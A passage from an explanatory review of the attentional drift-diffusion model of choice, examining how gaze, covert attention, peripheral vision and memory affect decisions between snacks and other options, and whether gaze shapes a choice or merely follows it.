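Krajbich and colleagues also simulated three rivals to the aDDM. In the first, gaze had no effect on the evidence, but people looked longer at an item when the evidence favoured it. This model could reproduce the link between looking time and choice only with too many fixations. In the second, something other than the evidence determined when the person decided, and the model predicted the effect of the last look incorrectly. The third lowered the bound for the item in view, but longer looks at an item did not increase the chance of choosing it. Krajbich and colleagues called these tests exploratory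 and said that their experiment could not by itself establish that gaze causes choices. Zylberberg and colleagues have since found that some of the aDDM's predictions fail in the same data.

### How much looking the worse item needs

The 82% in the table comes from averaging the two equations. Let p be the share of looking time that goes to the left item. Leaving out the noise, the average change in evidence per millisecond is

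d × [p(V_left − θV_right) + (1 − p)(θV_left − V_right)]

The items draw level when this equals zero. Multiplying out and collecting the terms that contain p gives

p(1 − θ)(V_left + V_right) = V_right − θV_left

and therefore

p = (V_right − θV_left) / ((1 − θ)(V_left + V_right))

For the crisps and the chocolate, this is (3 − 0.52 × 2) / (0.48 × 5) = 1.96 / 2.4, or about 82%. A related model in *Monkeys exhibit human-like gaze biases in economic decisions* also averages the evidence for each option over the time spent looking at it and away from it.

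When the crisps draw level with the chocolate, the shopper is just as likely to choose either. With the fitted values of d and σ, the standard formula for a drift-diffusion process gives her about a 12% chance of choosing the crisps if she looks only at the chocolate, 32% if she divides her time equally, and 61% if she looks only at the crisps. Gaze can therefore make a large difference to her choice between these two snacks, but looking only at the worse one does not guarantee that she will choose it.

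If the chocolate were worth 4 instead of 3, its weighted value would be higher than that of the crisps even if the person looked only at the crisps, because 0.52 × 4 is more than 2. In general, gaze can make up the difference only if the worse item's value is at least θ times that of the better one. The model therefore predicts that gaze matters most when the options are close in value.

### Does gaze multiply value or add to it?

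In the aDDM, the value of the item a person is not looking at is multiplied by a discount factor, θ. Gaze could instead give the item being looked at a fixed bonus, η, regardless of its value. Eum, Gonzalez and Rangel (2026) combine the two in *Attention and range-normalized sequential integration in aversive value-based choices*. Their average change in evidence is d(V_left − θV_right) + η while the person looks left, and d(θV_left − V_right) − η while the person looks right. The model has only the discount when η is 0, and only the bonus when θ is 1.

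The two versions differ in how much it matters where the person looks. The left-looking rate minus the right-looking rate is d(1 − θ)(V_left + V_right) with the discount alone, and 2η with the bonus alone. Under multiplication, gaze therefore has more influence when both options are good. In the multiplicative model with θ at 0.52, a snack worth 7 draws level with one worth 8 when it gets only 61% of looking time. An additive model set to give 82% for the first pair would give 82% for this one too.

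Multiplication also predicts faster choices between two good options. *Gaze Amplifies Value in Decision Making* tested both predictions in six eye-tracking data sets of 20 to 45 people each. The summed value of the options affected response times in all six data sets and the link between gaze and choice in most. The amplifying effect was stronger when people chose among many familiar items than among a few whose values they had learned during the experiment.

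The response times are weaker evidence than they seem, because Zylberberg and colleagues reproduced the faster choices with a model in which noise grows with the summed value of the options and gaze has no influence on the decision. According to an earlier version of their paper, *Behavioral Signatures of Post-Decisional Attention in Preferential Choice*, the additive and multiplicative models fitted the 2010 data about equally well.

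Losses provide a sharper test because the discount and an additive bonus predict opposite effects of gaze. If both options are worth −1 and θ is 0.52, looking at the left one gives −1 + 0.52 = −0.48, which pushes the person towards the right one. The discount makes the loss they are not looking at seem smaller, so they should favour that option. An additive bonus would still favour the option they are looking at.

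Eum and colleagues had people choose between lotteries in which they could only win money or only lose it. In one study, 72 people saw the odds as coloured dots, and in another, 50 people saw amounts and probabilities as numbers. In both studies, people favoured the lottery they had looked at longer and the one they had looked at last, about as strongly for losses as for gains. The researchers developed their analysis on half the participants in each study, then confirmed the result on the other half.

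This rules out a discount on raw values, but not multiplication altogether. People facing unavoidable losses may judge each option by how much better it is than the worst one, which makes every value positive or zero. Eum and colleagues found some support for this in the response times. People chose faster when both losses were milder, which a purely additive model does not predict.

When Eum and colleagues fitted the combined model, the bonus was about as large as a typical effect of value in the study with dots, and much smaller in the study with numbers. *A reinforcement learning and sequential sampling model constrained by gaze data* (Hayes and Touchard, 2026) also reported mixed results when people chose among symbols whose payoffs they had learned. An additive model predicted choices and response times best in the first experiment, with 83 people, and a multiplicative model did so in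 the second, with 50. It seems most likely that gaze has both additive and multiplicative effects, in proportions that depend on the task.

The dispute affects what an estimate of θ means. For gains in the study with dots, Eum and colleagues' average θ was about 0.2 when the discount had to account for the whole effect of gaze, and 0.72 when they also allowed a bonus. Both estimates came from the same people's choices and eye movements. A θ of 0.52 therefore doesn't show that people process 52% of what they are not looking at.

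### What goes into θ

The aDDM has no separate term for covert attention. While the shopper looks at the crisps, the model multiplies the chocolate's value by a constant θ. The equations are the same whether she is covertly attending to the chocolate, seeing it in peripheral vision without attending to it, or remembering it from a moment ago.

The assumption is least plausible during the first look, when the chocolate contributes to the evidence before she has looked at it. *Peripheral Visual Information Halves Attentional Choice Biases*, which simulates choices this way, calls the assumption unrealistic and says it worsens the model's fit. If she could see nothing of the chocolate in peripheral vision, θ should be 0 during that first look and rise once she had something to remember, but a single fitted θ averages over such changes.

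Very different mental processes can also produce the same θ. Suppose the shopper attends to only one snack at a time and gives no weight to the other, but her attention moves covertly to the snack out of view for a fraction q of each look. While her eyes are on the crisps, the average change in evidence is then

d[(1 − q)V_left − qV_right] = d(1 − q)[V_left − (q / (1 − q))V_right]

This is the aDDM's expression, except that q / (1 − q) replaces θ and the overall rate is slower. The same holds when she looks at the chocolate. A θ of 0.52 corresponds to a q of about 0.34. A shopper who covertly attends to the other snack for about a third of each look would therefore, on average, build up evidence as the model describes. So would a shopper who steadily gives the other snack about half the weight of the one she is looking at. In the first case, part of the covert attention could be the shift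 that comes just before each eye movement.

Individual differences suggest that covert attention, or something close to it, affects the estimates. In *Attention and Choice Across Domains*, Smith and Krajbich (2018) gave 44 students several kinds of choice, including snacks, gambles and ways of dividing money. Students whose gaze strongly predicted their choices in one task tended to show the same pattern in the others. Most also did a test with no choices and no eye movements. They kept their eyes on the centre of the screen while a cue flashed about 8° to one side, then reported which way a small ring opened. The ring appeared at various distances above or below the horizontal midline. Students whose performance fell more steeply with distance, a sign of "tunnel vision", tended to show a stronger link between looking time and choice.

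That result fits the idea that people who take in less of what lies outside their gaze depend more on where they look. But the test may partly measure peripheral sight, and a correlation across people does not show what any one person was doing during a choice. A more direct approach is to change what people can see of the option they are not looking at. *Peripheral Visual Information Halves Attentional Choice Biases* found that the estimate of θ fell when that option, a food, was hidden.

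## What people take from options they are not looking at

If people take in parts of an option without looking at them, their choices should sometimes depend on details they never fixated. In *Covert attention leads to fast and accurate decision-making*, Perkovic, Schoemann and colleagues (2022) reanalysed five published studies to look for such cases. Nobody had told the participants to attend to anything they were not looking at.

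Perkovic and colleagues count people as using covert attention when they evaluate an attribute of the options without looking directly at it and, as a result, choose the best option or reject the worst. A shopper might reject a snack because of a large warning label that she never looked at directly. An analyst who records any attribute people didn't fixate on as ignored would wrongly conclude that the label made no difference.

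Most participants used covert attention in this way. They used it more when the information was large or visually salient enough to identify easily in peripheral vision. They decided faster when they used it, and their accuracy remained high. Perkovic and colleagues suggest that people may spread their attention over several pieces of information at once.

It is hard to tell from a single choice whether someone used a label they had not fixated, because a person who ignored the labels on two snacks would still pick the better-labelled one half the time. But lucky choices would not depend on a label's size or salience, so the effect of these features is good evidence that people used some of what they had not fixated. This effect is also what one would expect from crowding.

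The results on speed and accuracy are weaker evidence of covert attention. Easy choices are fast and take few looks, so the ease of a choice could explain both the skipped label and the quick decision. And if a choice counts as covert only when it favours the best option or rules out the worst, high accuracy follows partly from the definition. The preprint, *Covert attention leads to fast and accurate decision making*, covered four studies and described people as gaining speed "without sacrificing accuracy". The published version makes the weaker claim of "retaining high levels of decision accuracy".

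Some of this information may also have been close to the point of gaze. On a screen 60 cm away, a label 2 cm from the fixated spot is only 2° from it, where sight is still fairly sharp. A small tracking error could make a real fixation on the label look like a miss. An experimenter has to remove the option people are not looking at to find out how much they gain from seeing it.

### Hiding the other snack

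The food experiment in *Peripheral Visual Information Halves Attentional Choice Biases*, by Eum, Dolbier and Rangel (2023), tested the effect of hiding the snack a participant was not looking at. The 50 participants first rated 60 snack foods twice each on a scale from 1 to 5. They then made 360 or 400 choices between two snacks, and at the end ate one of the snacks they had chosen. A white box marked the place of each snack. Both snacks stayed visible in half of the choices. In the other half, a gaze-contingent display showed only the snack the participant was looking at and left the other box empty.

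The researchers explored the data from the first 25 people, chose a set of analyses, and repeated them on the next 25, but did not preregister their plans. They also dropped people whose two sets of ratings disagreed too much or who chose no better than chance, so the results come from people with fairly stable preferences. The table gives the averages for all 50. Its fourth row applies the break-even formula to the crisps (rated 2) and the chocolate (rated 3).

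| Measure | Both snacks visible | Other snack hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of choosing the snack looked at last, if the person likes both equally | 2.5 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| The same odds as a probability | 71% | 83% |
| Estimated θ | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Share of looking time at which the crisps draw level with the chocolate | 82% | 68% |
| Rise in the probability of choosing a snack for each extra second of looking at it | 24 points | 24 points |
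| Choices of the higher-rated snack | 86.5% | 87.6% |

If the last look made no difference, the probability in the second row would be 50%. Hiding the other snack raised the last-fixation bias from 21 to 33 percentage points above that level, which is a doubling in terms of odds.

With θ at 0.29, the shopper is indifferent between the crisps and the chocolate when she spends (3 − 0.29 × 2) / (0.71 × 5) = 2.42 / 3.55, or about 68%, of her looking time on the crisps. So when she can't see the chocolate out of the corner of her eye, a less uneven split of looking time is enough to make her indifferent.

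People took about 520 milliseconds, or 32%, longer to choose when the snack they weren't looking at was hidden. They made roughly the same number of looks, about three per choice, but each look lasted about 165 milliseconds longer. The researchers suggest that a picture at the edge of vision may normally draw the eyes away sooner, or that people may need the extra time to work out the value of a snack they can't see.

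The stronger gaze bias did not make choices worse, partly because people looked longer at the better snack than at the worse one, and this difference was larger when the other snack was hidden. Since the bias favours whatever a person looks at, it then mostly favoured the better snack. The fitted model also had less random noise in the hidden condition, which could reflect the slower pace.

To find out which of these changes had caused the larger last-fixation bias, the researchers simulated choices with the fixation patterns and parameters of the visible condition, then replaced one component at a time with its hidden-condition counterpart. Replacing θ alone produced most of the increase in bias, while replacing the fixation patterns or the other parameters did not.

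However, hiding the other snack doubles the effect of gaze only by some measures. The doubling holds for the last look and for θ, but an extra second of looking at a snack was associated with the same 24-percentage-point increase in the chance of choosing it in both conditions (fifth row of the table). An unusually long first look raised the chance of choosing that snack when both were visible, but not when the other was hidden, and the fitted model could not reproduce this difference.

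The size of the drop in θ is also uncertain. Estimates for the two groups of 25 were nearly the same in the visible condition (0.54 and 0.51) but differed more in the hidden condition (0.38 and 0.20). For all 50 people, the 95% interval for the difference between conditions runs from 0.12 to 0.35, so the drop is real but could be fairly small or much larger than the average.

### What memory can supply

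The θ of 0.29 in the hidden condition may be the most informative number, because a value above zero means people gave weight to a snack they could not see. Eum, Dolbier and Rangel conclude that people covertly attend to the other snack once they have seen it, and suggest that hiding it reduces this covert attention. People may well attend to the empty box, but the box contains no information about the snack, so the snack's value has to come from memory.

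After the first look, people spent less time looking at the snack in view if they had rated the other one highly. This happened even when the other snack was hidden, which is another sign that they remembered it.

Memory may contribute more than 0.29 suggests, because that figure includes the first look, when people had nothing to remember about the hidden snack. That look took up roughly a quarter of the average choice. If θ was zero during the first look and constant afterwards, the later value would have to be about 0.4 to produce an overall average of 0.29. This rough estimate suggests that memory alone could account for much of the weight people give to a snack they are not looking at.

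Subtracting 0.29 from 0.52 doesn't isolate the contribution of peripheral vision, because people may rely less on memory when both snacks are visible than when one is hidden. People who can see the chocolate out of the corner of their eye have less reason to memorise it, while people who can't may try harder to remember it, perhaps during those extra 165 milliseconds per look.

Estimates of θ also varied between people, and 7 of the 50 had one below zero in the hidden condition. Their true values were probably near zero and the estimates noisy, since the uncertainty interval for each of them included zero. These people may have made almost no use of a snack once it disappeared. A true value below zero would mean that a tastier hidden snack made them more inclined to choose the one in view.

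In an experiment by Weilbächer and colleagues, which Eum, Dolbier and Rangel compare with their own, people had to recall all the options from memory. The average θ was 0.12 when the options were hidden and 0.42 when they were visible. The lower θ means that gaze was more strongly linked to choice when the options were hidden. Sharper vision of the option people were looking at can't explain this, because there was no option to see. Perhaps looking at the place where a snack used to be helps people remember it.

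*Dynamic attribute activation explains gaze biases in choice* (Yang and Bhatia, 2026) proposes a model in which gaze affects choices by activating particular attributes of an option in the person's mind. If that is right, a θ below 1 may partly measure how much harder it is to think about something while looking elsewhere. An eye tracker can't distinguish this difficulty from poor peripheral sight.

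### Testing attention in the middle of a choice

Memory and covert attention are hard to separate with only gaze and choice data. In *Covert attention is flexibly allocated in value-guided choice*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2025) added a direct test of attention. Their 31 participants each made 320 choices.

1. Three patches appear on the screen. Two of them contain 100 dots each, in a mixture of orange and cyan, and these are the options. The third contains no coloured dots and serves as a control.
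2. The participant looks around freely, trying to find the option with the larger share of dots in the colour that pays.
3. When the participant has looked at an option for 220 milliseconds, a letter flashes at each of the three patches for 150 milliseconds. On half of the trials this happens during the look at the first option, and on the other half during the look at the second.
4. The participant carries on and chooses an option.
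5. The participant reports the letters. This has no effect on the reward, which depends only on the choice.

The letters are an attention probe. If a participant can report the letter at a patch they were not looking at, they were probably attending to that patch when the letter appeared. As in the snack experiment, both options stayed visible in some blocks, and in others an option's dots appeared only while the participant looked at it.

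Participants reported the letter at the other option more accurately than the letter at the control patch, although they were looking at neither place. They were also more accurate when the other option was worth more than the one they were looking at. Both differences remained after Li and colleagues corrected for each letter's distance from the point of gaze. With that correction, participants also reported the other option's letter less accurately when its dots were hidden. So covert attention seems to vary from moment to moment with what is useful and valuable, whereas the aDDM applies the same discount to the other option throughout a choice.

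Li and colleagues also found the usual last-fixation bias, which was stronger when the other option was hidden. This replicates the snack experiment with a different kind of choice. The new result is that the bias was weaker on trials where participants had correctly reported the letter at the option they did not look at last. People were apparently less inclined to pass over that option when they attended to it covertly. They report significance levels for these effects (mostly p < 0.001) but not effect sizes, so it is difficult to say how much of the bias covert attention removes.

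The letter reports may have been better at the second option partly because attention shifts to a location just before the eyes move there. After looking at the first option for 220 milliseconds, a participant would often have been about to look at the second, and almost never at the control patch. The effect of value could arise in the same way if people leave a poor option sooner when a better one is available. Comparing only trials on which the eyes stayed on the first option well after the letters disappeared would settle this.

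The colour of the dots may also have affected the results. An option was worth more if it contained more dots of the paying colour, and participants were searching for that colour. People searching for a colour tend to attend to places that contain it, whether or not they have worked out what those places are worth. The value of a favourite chocolate bar is not so simply related to its appearance.

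The letters themselves may also have drawn attention. A sudden flicker does so automatically, as in Posner's task, and participants had practised with the letters and knew they would appear on every trial. This is not a serious problem for the comparisons between patches, because a letter flashed at all three at once, but it is more of a problem for the link with choice. The flash may have drawn attention to an option that a participant would otherwise have neglected. The experiment would then show how covert attention can affect a choice, but not how often it does so in ordinary shopping. Omitting the letters on randomly chosen trials would show whether they change the last-fixation bias.

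The link with choice is also a correlation across trials. Attending to an option may make people more likely to choose it, but people may also attend more to an option they already lean towards. In a preprint from January 2026, *Bidirectional links between covert attention and value-guided choice*, the same researchers report that an option's value biases covert attention towards it, and that covert attention in turn alters how people value the option and what they choose.

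They also describe covert and overt attention as having "competing" influences on choice. This fits the earlier result, since looking at one option favours it, while covertly attending to the other works against it. If the claim holds up, a record of gaze would sometimes be misleading as well as incomplete, because it would point to one option while some of the person's attention was helping the other. A June 2026 revision of the preprint is titled *Covert attention dynamically shapes decision making*.

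### Where the first look goes

In the experiment by Eum, Dolbier and Rangel, people's first look went to the better snack no more often than chance, whether or not both snacks were visible. Seeing both out of the corner of the eye therefore did not seem to guide the first look toward the better one. People usually looked left first, about 76% of the time with both snacks visible and 80% with one hidden.

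Under some conditions, monkeys take in more from options they are not looking at. Cavanagh, Malalasekera and colleagues (2019), in *Visual fixation patterns during economic choice reflect covert valuation processes*, recorded two macaques making about 21,000 choices between pairs of images. Each image stood for an amount of reward or a probability of getting it. The monkeys could look wherever they liked and chose by moving a joystick. They had seen some images more than 100 times and had learned others that same day.

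With the familiar images, the monkeys' first look usually went to the better one. For one monkey, that look typically arrived within 137 milliseconds of the images appearing, and for the other, within 169. So the monkeys must have judged the images, at least roughly, before looking at either. With the new images, first looks were close to random at the start of a session but followed the images' value once the monkeys had experienced each one about 20 times.

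The more valuable the other image was, the sooner the monkeys looked away from the first and the more likely they were to look at the other. When they looked at only one image, the value of the other still affected their choice, though less than the value of the one they had looked at. This result rules out a simpler account in which the monkeys compared the image they were looking at with the average of all the images and ignored the actual alternative.

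Cavanagh and colleagues use "covert evaluation" for any processing of an image outside the fovea. They did not test where the monkeys' attention was, so the results show that the monkeys used peripheral vision to judge the value of images they had not looked at, but not necessarily that they used covert attention in Posner's sense.

Cavanagh and colleagues think familiarity explains the difference between monkeys and people, because human experiments tend to use many items and show each only a few times. For the second group in the snack experiment, each food appeared 20 times among the choices, which is about when the monkeys' first looks began to follow value. But people also know snack foods from daily life, and Cavanagh and colleagues think it plausible that such a mechanism works for a favourite snack. The human results give little support to that idea so far. Photographs of snacks may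 be too cluttered to identify that quickly in peripheral vision, or the habit of looking left may be too strong.

People's first looks follow value when a simple visual feature reveals it. In *Time to Pay Attention?* (Roberts, Teoh and Hutcherson, 2021), 40 students received some points and then chose between a gamble and a sure outcome. The sure outcome was either a gain (such as "keep 15 points" out of 60) or the equivalent loss ("lose 45 points"). Two pie charts about 14° apart showed the options, with one shade of grey for gains and another for losses. The options swapped sides at random, so students could aim their first look at a particular option only by seeing its shade in peripheral vision.

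With no time limit, students looked at the gamble first on 42% of trials when the sure outcome was a gain and 58% when it was a loss. With one second to choose, the figures were 32% and 60%. They tended to look first at the more attractive shade, and for gains the tendency was stronger when they were in a hurry. Smith and Krajbich found something similar in students who divided money between themselves and another person, with the payoffs shown as coloured bars. The 14 students who nearly always chose selfishly were more likely to look first at the option that paid them more when the gap between their own two payoffs was larger.

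A random first look is weak evidence that someone ignored the other option, because it shows only that the person had not worked out which option was better before their eyes began to move. By the second or third look, they have had much more time to take in information about the other option through peripheral vision.

The experiment by Roberts and colleagues also suggests that people make limited use of such information. Students looked at only one option on 54% of trials under the one-second limit, compared with 12% with unlimited time. In both conditions, they rarely chose an option they had not looked at. Peripheral vision may have helped them decide where to look first, but not been enough for them to choose an option without looking at it, since the number of points was in small print. Some students may also have looked only at an option whose shade had already attracted them.

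First looks can also mislead about what an animal prefers. When one image was new and the other familiar, the monkeys tended to look at the new one first but did not choose it more often, so an analyst who took first looks as a sign of preference would have wrongly concluded that they liked novelty. The monkeys also chose accurately among new images early in a session, while their first looks were still nearly random. Cavanagh and colleagues infer that separate processes guide the eyes and the choice.

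### Value signals while the eyes are still

Researchers can also test whether covert attention changes the value of an option by recording from single brain cells. The orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes, contains cells whose activity varies with the size of an expected reward. Xie, Nie and Yang (2018), in *Covert shift of attention modulates the value encoding in the orbitofrontal cortex*, recorded such cells in two monkeys that kept their gaze on the centre of a screen.

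Two shapes appeared, one on each side, 7° or 10° from the centre. Each shape stood for between zero and eight drops of juice. The monkeys did not choose between them. At the end of each trial, the computer picked one shape at random and delivered its juice. On some trials, one shape rotated quickly back and forth for a tenth of a second. This movement carried no information about the reward but was likely to draw the monkey's attention.

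Without the rotation, the cells responded to a pair much as they did to the more valuable shape alone. When the less valuable shape rotated, their activity moved towards the level for that shape. Of the 110 cells that signalled value, 43 responded differently depending on which shape had rotated, and 40 of those shifted towards the value of the rotated shape. The shift was nearly complete when the two rewards were close, such as eight drops and four, and smaller when they were far apart. The average effect across all 110 cells was modest, though.

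Xie and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the cells represent the value of whichever item the monkey is attending to. If so, a shopper who covertly shifted attention to the chocolate while still looking at the crisps could briefly represent the chocolate's value instead of the crisps'. This would fit the account in which θ comes from covert switching rather than a steady discount.

However, Xie and colleagues inferred attention from the rotation, which changed neither the monkeys' gaze nor their pupils, rather than measuring it. Two of the researchers later reached a different conclusion in a more careful test, *Reward salience but not spatial attention dominates the value representation* (Zhang, Xie and Yang, 2022). Two monkeys did a version of Posner's task in which a cue indicated which of two reward pictures would change in brightness. They had to report the change without looking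 at either picture.

The monkeys shifted their attention to the cued picture. One of them detected 94% of changes at the cued picture and 90% at the other, and it responded about 10 milliseconds faster at the cued one. The activity of cells in another part of the frontal lobe also showed where the monkeys were attending. But the value cells in the orbitofrontal cortex hardly responded to these shifts. They kept signaling the more valuable picture, even when the monkey was attending to the other one.

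Zhang and colleagues conclude that these cells respond mainly to whatever stands out, because of either its learned reward or a sudden visual change. That would explain the earlier result, since the rotating shape stood out visually. This interpretation leaves little direct evidence from these cells that voluntary covert attention to an option changes its value signal. Voluntary looking may have a larger effect. *Overt Attention toward Appetitive Cues Enhances Their Subjective Value* reports that more cells in this region represented the value of the item a monkey was looking at than that of the other item, although it also cites a study that found no effect of gaze.

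In both experiments where the monkeys kept their eyes still, they did not have to choose between the items. A monkey that has to compare two rewards may use covert attention differently from one that only waits for juice or watches for a change in brightness. The recordings therefore don't contradict the letter experiments, but give them little support.

### Tunnel vision and the influence of gaze

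The link that Smith and Krajbich found between "tunnel vision" and the influence of gaze is modest. Among the 32 students with usable data, tunnel vision had a correlation of 0.37 with the share of trials on which a student chose the option they had looked at for longer, so it would account for about 14% of the variation between students in that share.

The result is fragile. Four students did better on the test as the target moved further out, which is the opposite of tunnel vision. Without them, the correlation was 0.31 and no longer statistically significant. The correlation for the link between looking time and choice also varied by type of choice. It was 0.41 for single snacks and 0.56 for gambles over money, but close to zero for gambles over snacks.

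The effect of the last look had a different relationship with tunnel vision. The correlation was 0.03 for single snacks and −0.49 when students divided money, so students with more tunnel vision showed a weaker effect in the money task. This is almost the reverse of the hidden-snack experiment, where removing the other snack strengthened the effect of the last look and did not change the effect of looking time. If both studies measured what happens when people take in less from the side, we would expect both to find a change in the same aspect of behaviour.

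The two studies differ in several ways, and with 32 students the correlations are imprecise. Still, their disagreement is a reason not to treat looking time and the last look as interchangeable measures of how attention affects choice. The last look is the more doubtful measure if, as Zylberberg and colleagues argue, much of the link between gaze and choice arises after people have made up their minds.

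## Whether gaze shapes a choice or follows it

The aDDM explains the link between looking time and choice, and the last-fixation bias, by assuming that gaze shifts the evidence towards the option being looked at before the decision. The same correlations would appear if people decided first and then looked at what they had picked. In *Attention Biases Preferential Choice by Enhancing an Option's Value*, Pleskac, Yu and colleagues (2023) point out that if people chose by reaching for an item, recordings would show a "hand cascade", in which the hand moved closer to the chosen item as the choice approached, but nobody would conclude that the reach had created the preference.

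### Two meanings of "covert"

Researchers in this debate speak of covert decisions as well as covert attention. A covert decision is one that a person has made but not yet reported. The shopper may covertly attend to the chocolate while she is still undecided. She may also have chosen the chocolate and be looking straight at it as she reaches for it, in which case only her decision is hidden.

Covert attention and covert decisions cause different errors in a gaze record. Covert attention leaves the record incomplete. After a covert decision, the tracker keeps recording, and nothing in the record marks when the person made up her mind. An analyst will therefore count post-decision gaze, which is looking at an option after inwardly settling on it but before reporting the choice, as looking that led to the decision.

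### Experiments that change where people look

Researchers can separate cause from effect by changing where people look independently of what they prefer. Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017), in *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making*, did this with a visual judgment. Participants memorised the tilt of a target line, then chose which of two other lines, shown on opposite sides of the screen, was closer to it in tilt. In a first experiment, 25 people looked freely and answered when they were ready. Gaze and choice were correlated in the usual ways, and the best-fitting θ was 0.36, close to the 0.3 that Krajbich and colleagues had found for snacks.

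In the second experiment, with 20 people, the computer secretly picked one of the two lines at random to favour on each trial. It showed the favoured line first and added the other about 450 milliseconds later. Once the participant had looked at the favoured line for at least 800 milliseconds and at the other for at least 200, both lines vanished and the participant had to choose. Nobody reported noticing that their gaze controlled the timing. On trials where the procedure worked, people looked at the favoured line for an average of 814 milliseconds and at the other for 509. When the two lines were equally close to the target, people chose the left one 14 percentage points more often when it was favoured than when the right one was.

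That is about 7 points either way from an even split. In the first experiment, where people looked freely, looking at a line for an extra 300 milliseconds was associated with a rise of about 6 points in the probability of choosing it. The two figures are close enough that most of the link between looking time and choice could be causal in this task. The effect of the last look is harder to explain, because its direction changed the probability of choosing the left of two equally good lines by 51 points in the first experiment, while the fitted aDDM produced a change of only 26.

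In the second experiment, the favoured line was also the first to appear, so part of its advantage may have come from being first. To check this, Tavares and colleagues split the trials by which line people looked at longer, and found a reliable bias only when it was the favoured line. But a participant who already leaned towards the other line might have looked at it longer for that reason, so this comparison is no longer randomised. The researchers also discarded the 24% of trials that reached a three-second limit, although they report that including them did not change the pattern.

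Pleskac and colleagues compared preference with perception. Their 61 participants saw two circles of flickering dots and imagined them as fish surfacing in two ponds. The number of dots changed 20 times a second around a fixed average. Thirty-one people chose a pond to fish in and earned whatever surfaced at the next instant, while the other 30 judged which pond had more fish on average. Just before the ponds appeared, a red dot flashed for 67 milliseconds in the centre or to one side. Participants knew it carried no information about the better pond, but when it flashed to one side, it still drew their first look there and kept them looking at that side for longer.

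Moving the flash from one side to the other had the same effect on choices as 11 extra dots in the preference task and 8 in the perceptual task. The ponds had 110 to 150 dots on average. Pleskac and colleagues interpret the 3-dot difference as a sign that attention raises an option's value, beyond making it look brighter or fuller. However, people in the preference task were also less sensitive to the number of dots. At the sensitivities the researchers report, moving the flash would shift choices between two equal ponds by roughly 16 percentage points in both tasks. When they compared only 20 pairs of participants with similar sensitivity, the difference between the tasks fell from 3 dots to 2.

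In the second study, two ponds, one red and one blue, took turns in the centre of the screen, so people did not need to move their eyes. The first pond was on view for between 33% and 75% of the time, and 63 students chose between the ponds when prompted. Raising a pond's share of the time from the shortest to the longest affected choices as much as adding 39 dots to it in the preference task and 33 in the perceptual one. Since the experimenters set the times, the students' preferences could not have caused the longer viewing. But a longer showing also displays more dots in total, so a student who went by the total would favour that pond even if attention did not change its value.

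The last-look effect seems to be much weaker when an experimenter controls what people see than when they choose where to look. In this study, when each pond appeared just once, students chose the second one about 53% of the time. In the snack experiment by Eum, Dolbier and Rangel, where people looked freely at two visible snacks, they chose the one they looked at last 71% of the time when they liked both equally. The tasks differ, and the aDDM would predict some of the difference in results, because people who can stop when they like tend to stop while the evidence is moving towards the item in view.

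Other experiments have mostly found small effects. Zylberberg and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bhatnagar and Orquin in which manipulating attention typically shifted choices by 2 to 4% from a baseline of 50%. Tavares and colleagues suggest that earlier manipulations did little because they barely shifted people's attention. Zylberberg and colleagues suggest instead that the aDDM overestimates the effect of gaze because it counts looking that came after the decision as a cause of it. Both explanations could be partly right, and under either one the experiments support a causal effect of looking. In the best of them, a few hundred milliseconds of looking shifted choices by several percentage points.

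### Brain activity during a slow choice

People usually choose between snacks too quickly for functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to track the process, because it measures changes in blood oxygen over seconds. Shevlin and colleagues (2026), in *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex*, therefore slowed the choice down. Each option was a lottery over three to six snacks that participants had rated beforehand. Every 4 to 8 seconds, one random snack from each lottery appeared on the screen for two seconds. Participants watched as many of these draws as they liked, six on average, and then chose a lottery.

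The 20 people with usable eye-tracking data tended to choose the lottery whose snacks they had looked at longer. The effect was almost unchanged when the researchers left out the final draw, so a glance at the chosen side just before the key press cannot explain it. The effect was fairly mild, with an average θ of 0.77.

Shevlin and colleagues then looked for brain regions whose activity tracked the accumulated evidence. Activity in the pre-supplementary motor area, a part of the frontal lobe that helps to prepare actions, rose as the total value of past draws came to favour one lottery. It also tracked a version of that total that weighted each snack by how long the person had looked at it. This result held across several analyses. Results in other regions were mixed. Activity in the striatum, for example, fell as the gaze-weighted value of the snacks on the screen rose, the opposite of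 what the researchers expected.

Shevlin and colleagues conclude that gaze feeds into the evidence throughout a decision. Their results fit that view, but they did not control where people looked. Someone who was coming to prefer the left lottery may have looked more at its snacks as a result, and the gaze-weighted total would then have grown with the preference. The brain data make it unlikely that gaze matters only in the last moments, but they don't show whether gaze or preference changed first.

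### Two predictions that failed

Zylberberg and colleagues instead asked which patterns ordinary recordings should show if the aDDM is right, but not if gaze only follows the decision. Krajbich, one of the three authors, helped create the aDDM.

Their first prediction is that the last-fixation bias should be stronger when people like both snacks, because gaze acts on value by multiplication and so has more influence when both options are good. If θ is 0.3, a look of the same length pushes the evidence four times as far when the shopper rates both snacks at 8 as when she rates both at 2. Simulations of the aDDM confirmed the stronger bias.

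In four sets of snack choices, including the 2010 data, the bias did not grow in this way. As the total value of the snacks rose, the bias either showed no significant change or became significantly weaker. Ting and Gluth had reported a similar result in 2025.

The second prediction is that people will spend a larger share of their looking time on the item they choose when they had rated it lower than the alternative. In the earlier example, the shopper's chance of choosing the lower-rated crisps was 12% if she looked only at the chocolate, 32% if she divided her time equally, and 61% if she looked only at the crisps. Suppose she looks in each of these three ways equally often. When she chooses the crisps, she will have spent an average of 73% of her looking time on them, because most of those choices come when she looked only at them. When she chooses the chocolate, the average will be only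 63%, because she often chooses it even without looking at it much.

If gaze shapes choices, people should generally choose a snack they rated lower only when they look at it enough to make up for the lower rating. The gap in looking time between the chosen and the rejected snack should therefore be larger in these choices than when people choose the snack they rated higher. Zylberberg and colleagues compared the gaps for the two kinds of choice in data from six studies and found no significant difference in any of them.

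Variants of the model still predicted too large a gap for choices against the ratings, both when gaze added a fixed bonus instead of multiplying value and when the drift rate varied randomly from trial to trial. Two models in which people direct their gaze to gather information efficiently also predicted too large a gap for these choices.

The second test assumes that the ratings reflect people's true preferences and that the length of a look does not depend on how much the person likes the snack. If someone's ratings are unreliable, some choices that seem to contradict them are really choices of the preferred snack, which would blur the predicted difference. People also actually look slightly longer at the better snack, which widens the gap when they choose it and narrows it when they don't. When a reviewer suggested a newer model by Gluth and colleagues, Zylberberg and colleagues said in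 their published reply that their version of it failed in the same way, but might succeed if the length of looks could depend on value. So the tests count against the aDDM in its current forms, but they do not rule out every model in which gaze affects the decision.

### A model in which the eyes follow the decision

To see how much post-decision gaze could explain by itself, Zylberberg and colleagues built a model in which gaze does not affect the decision.

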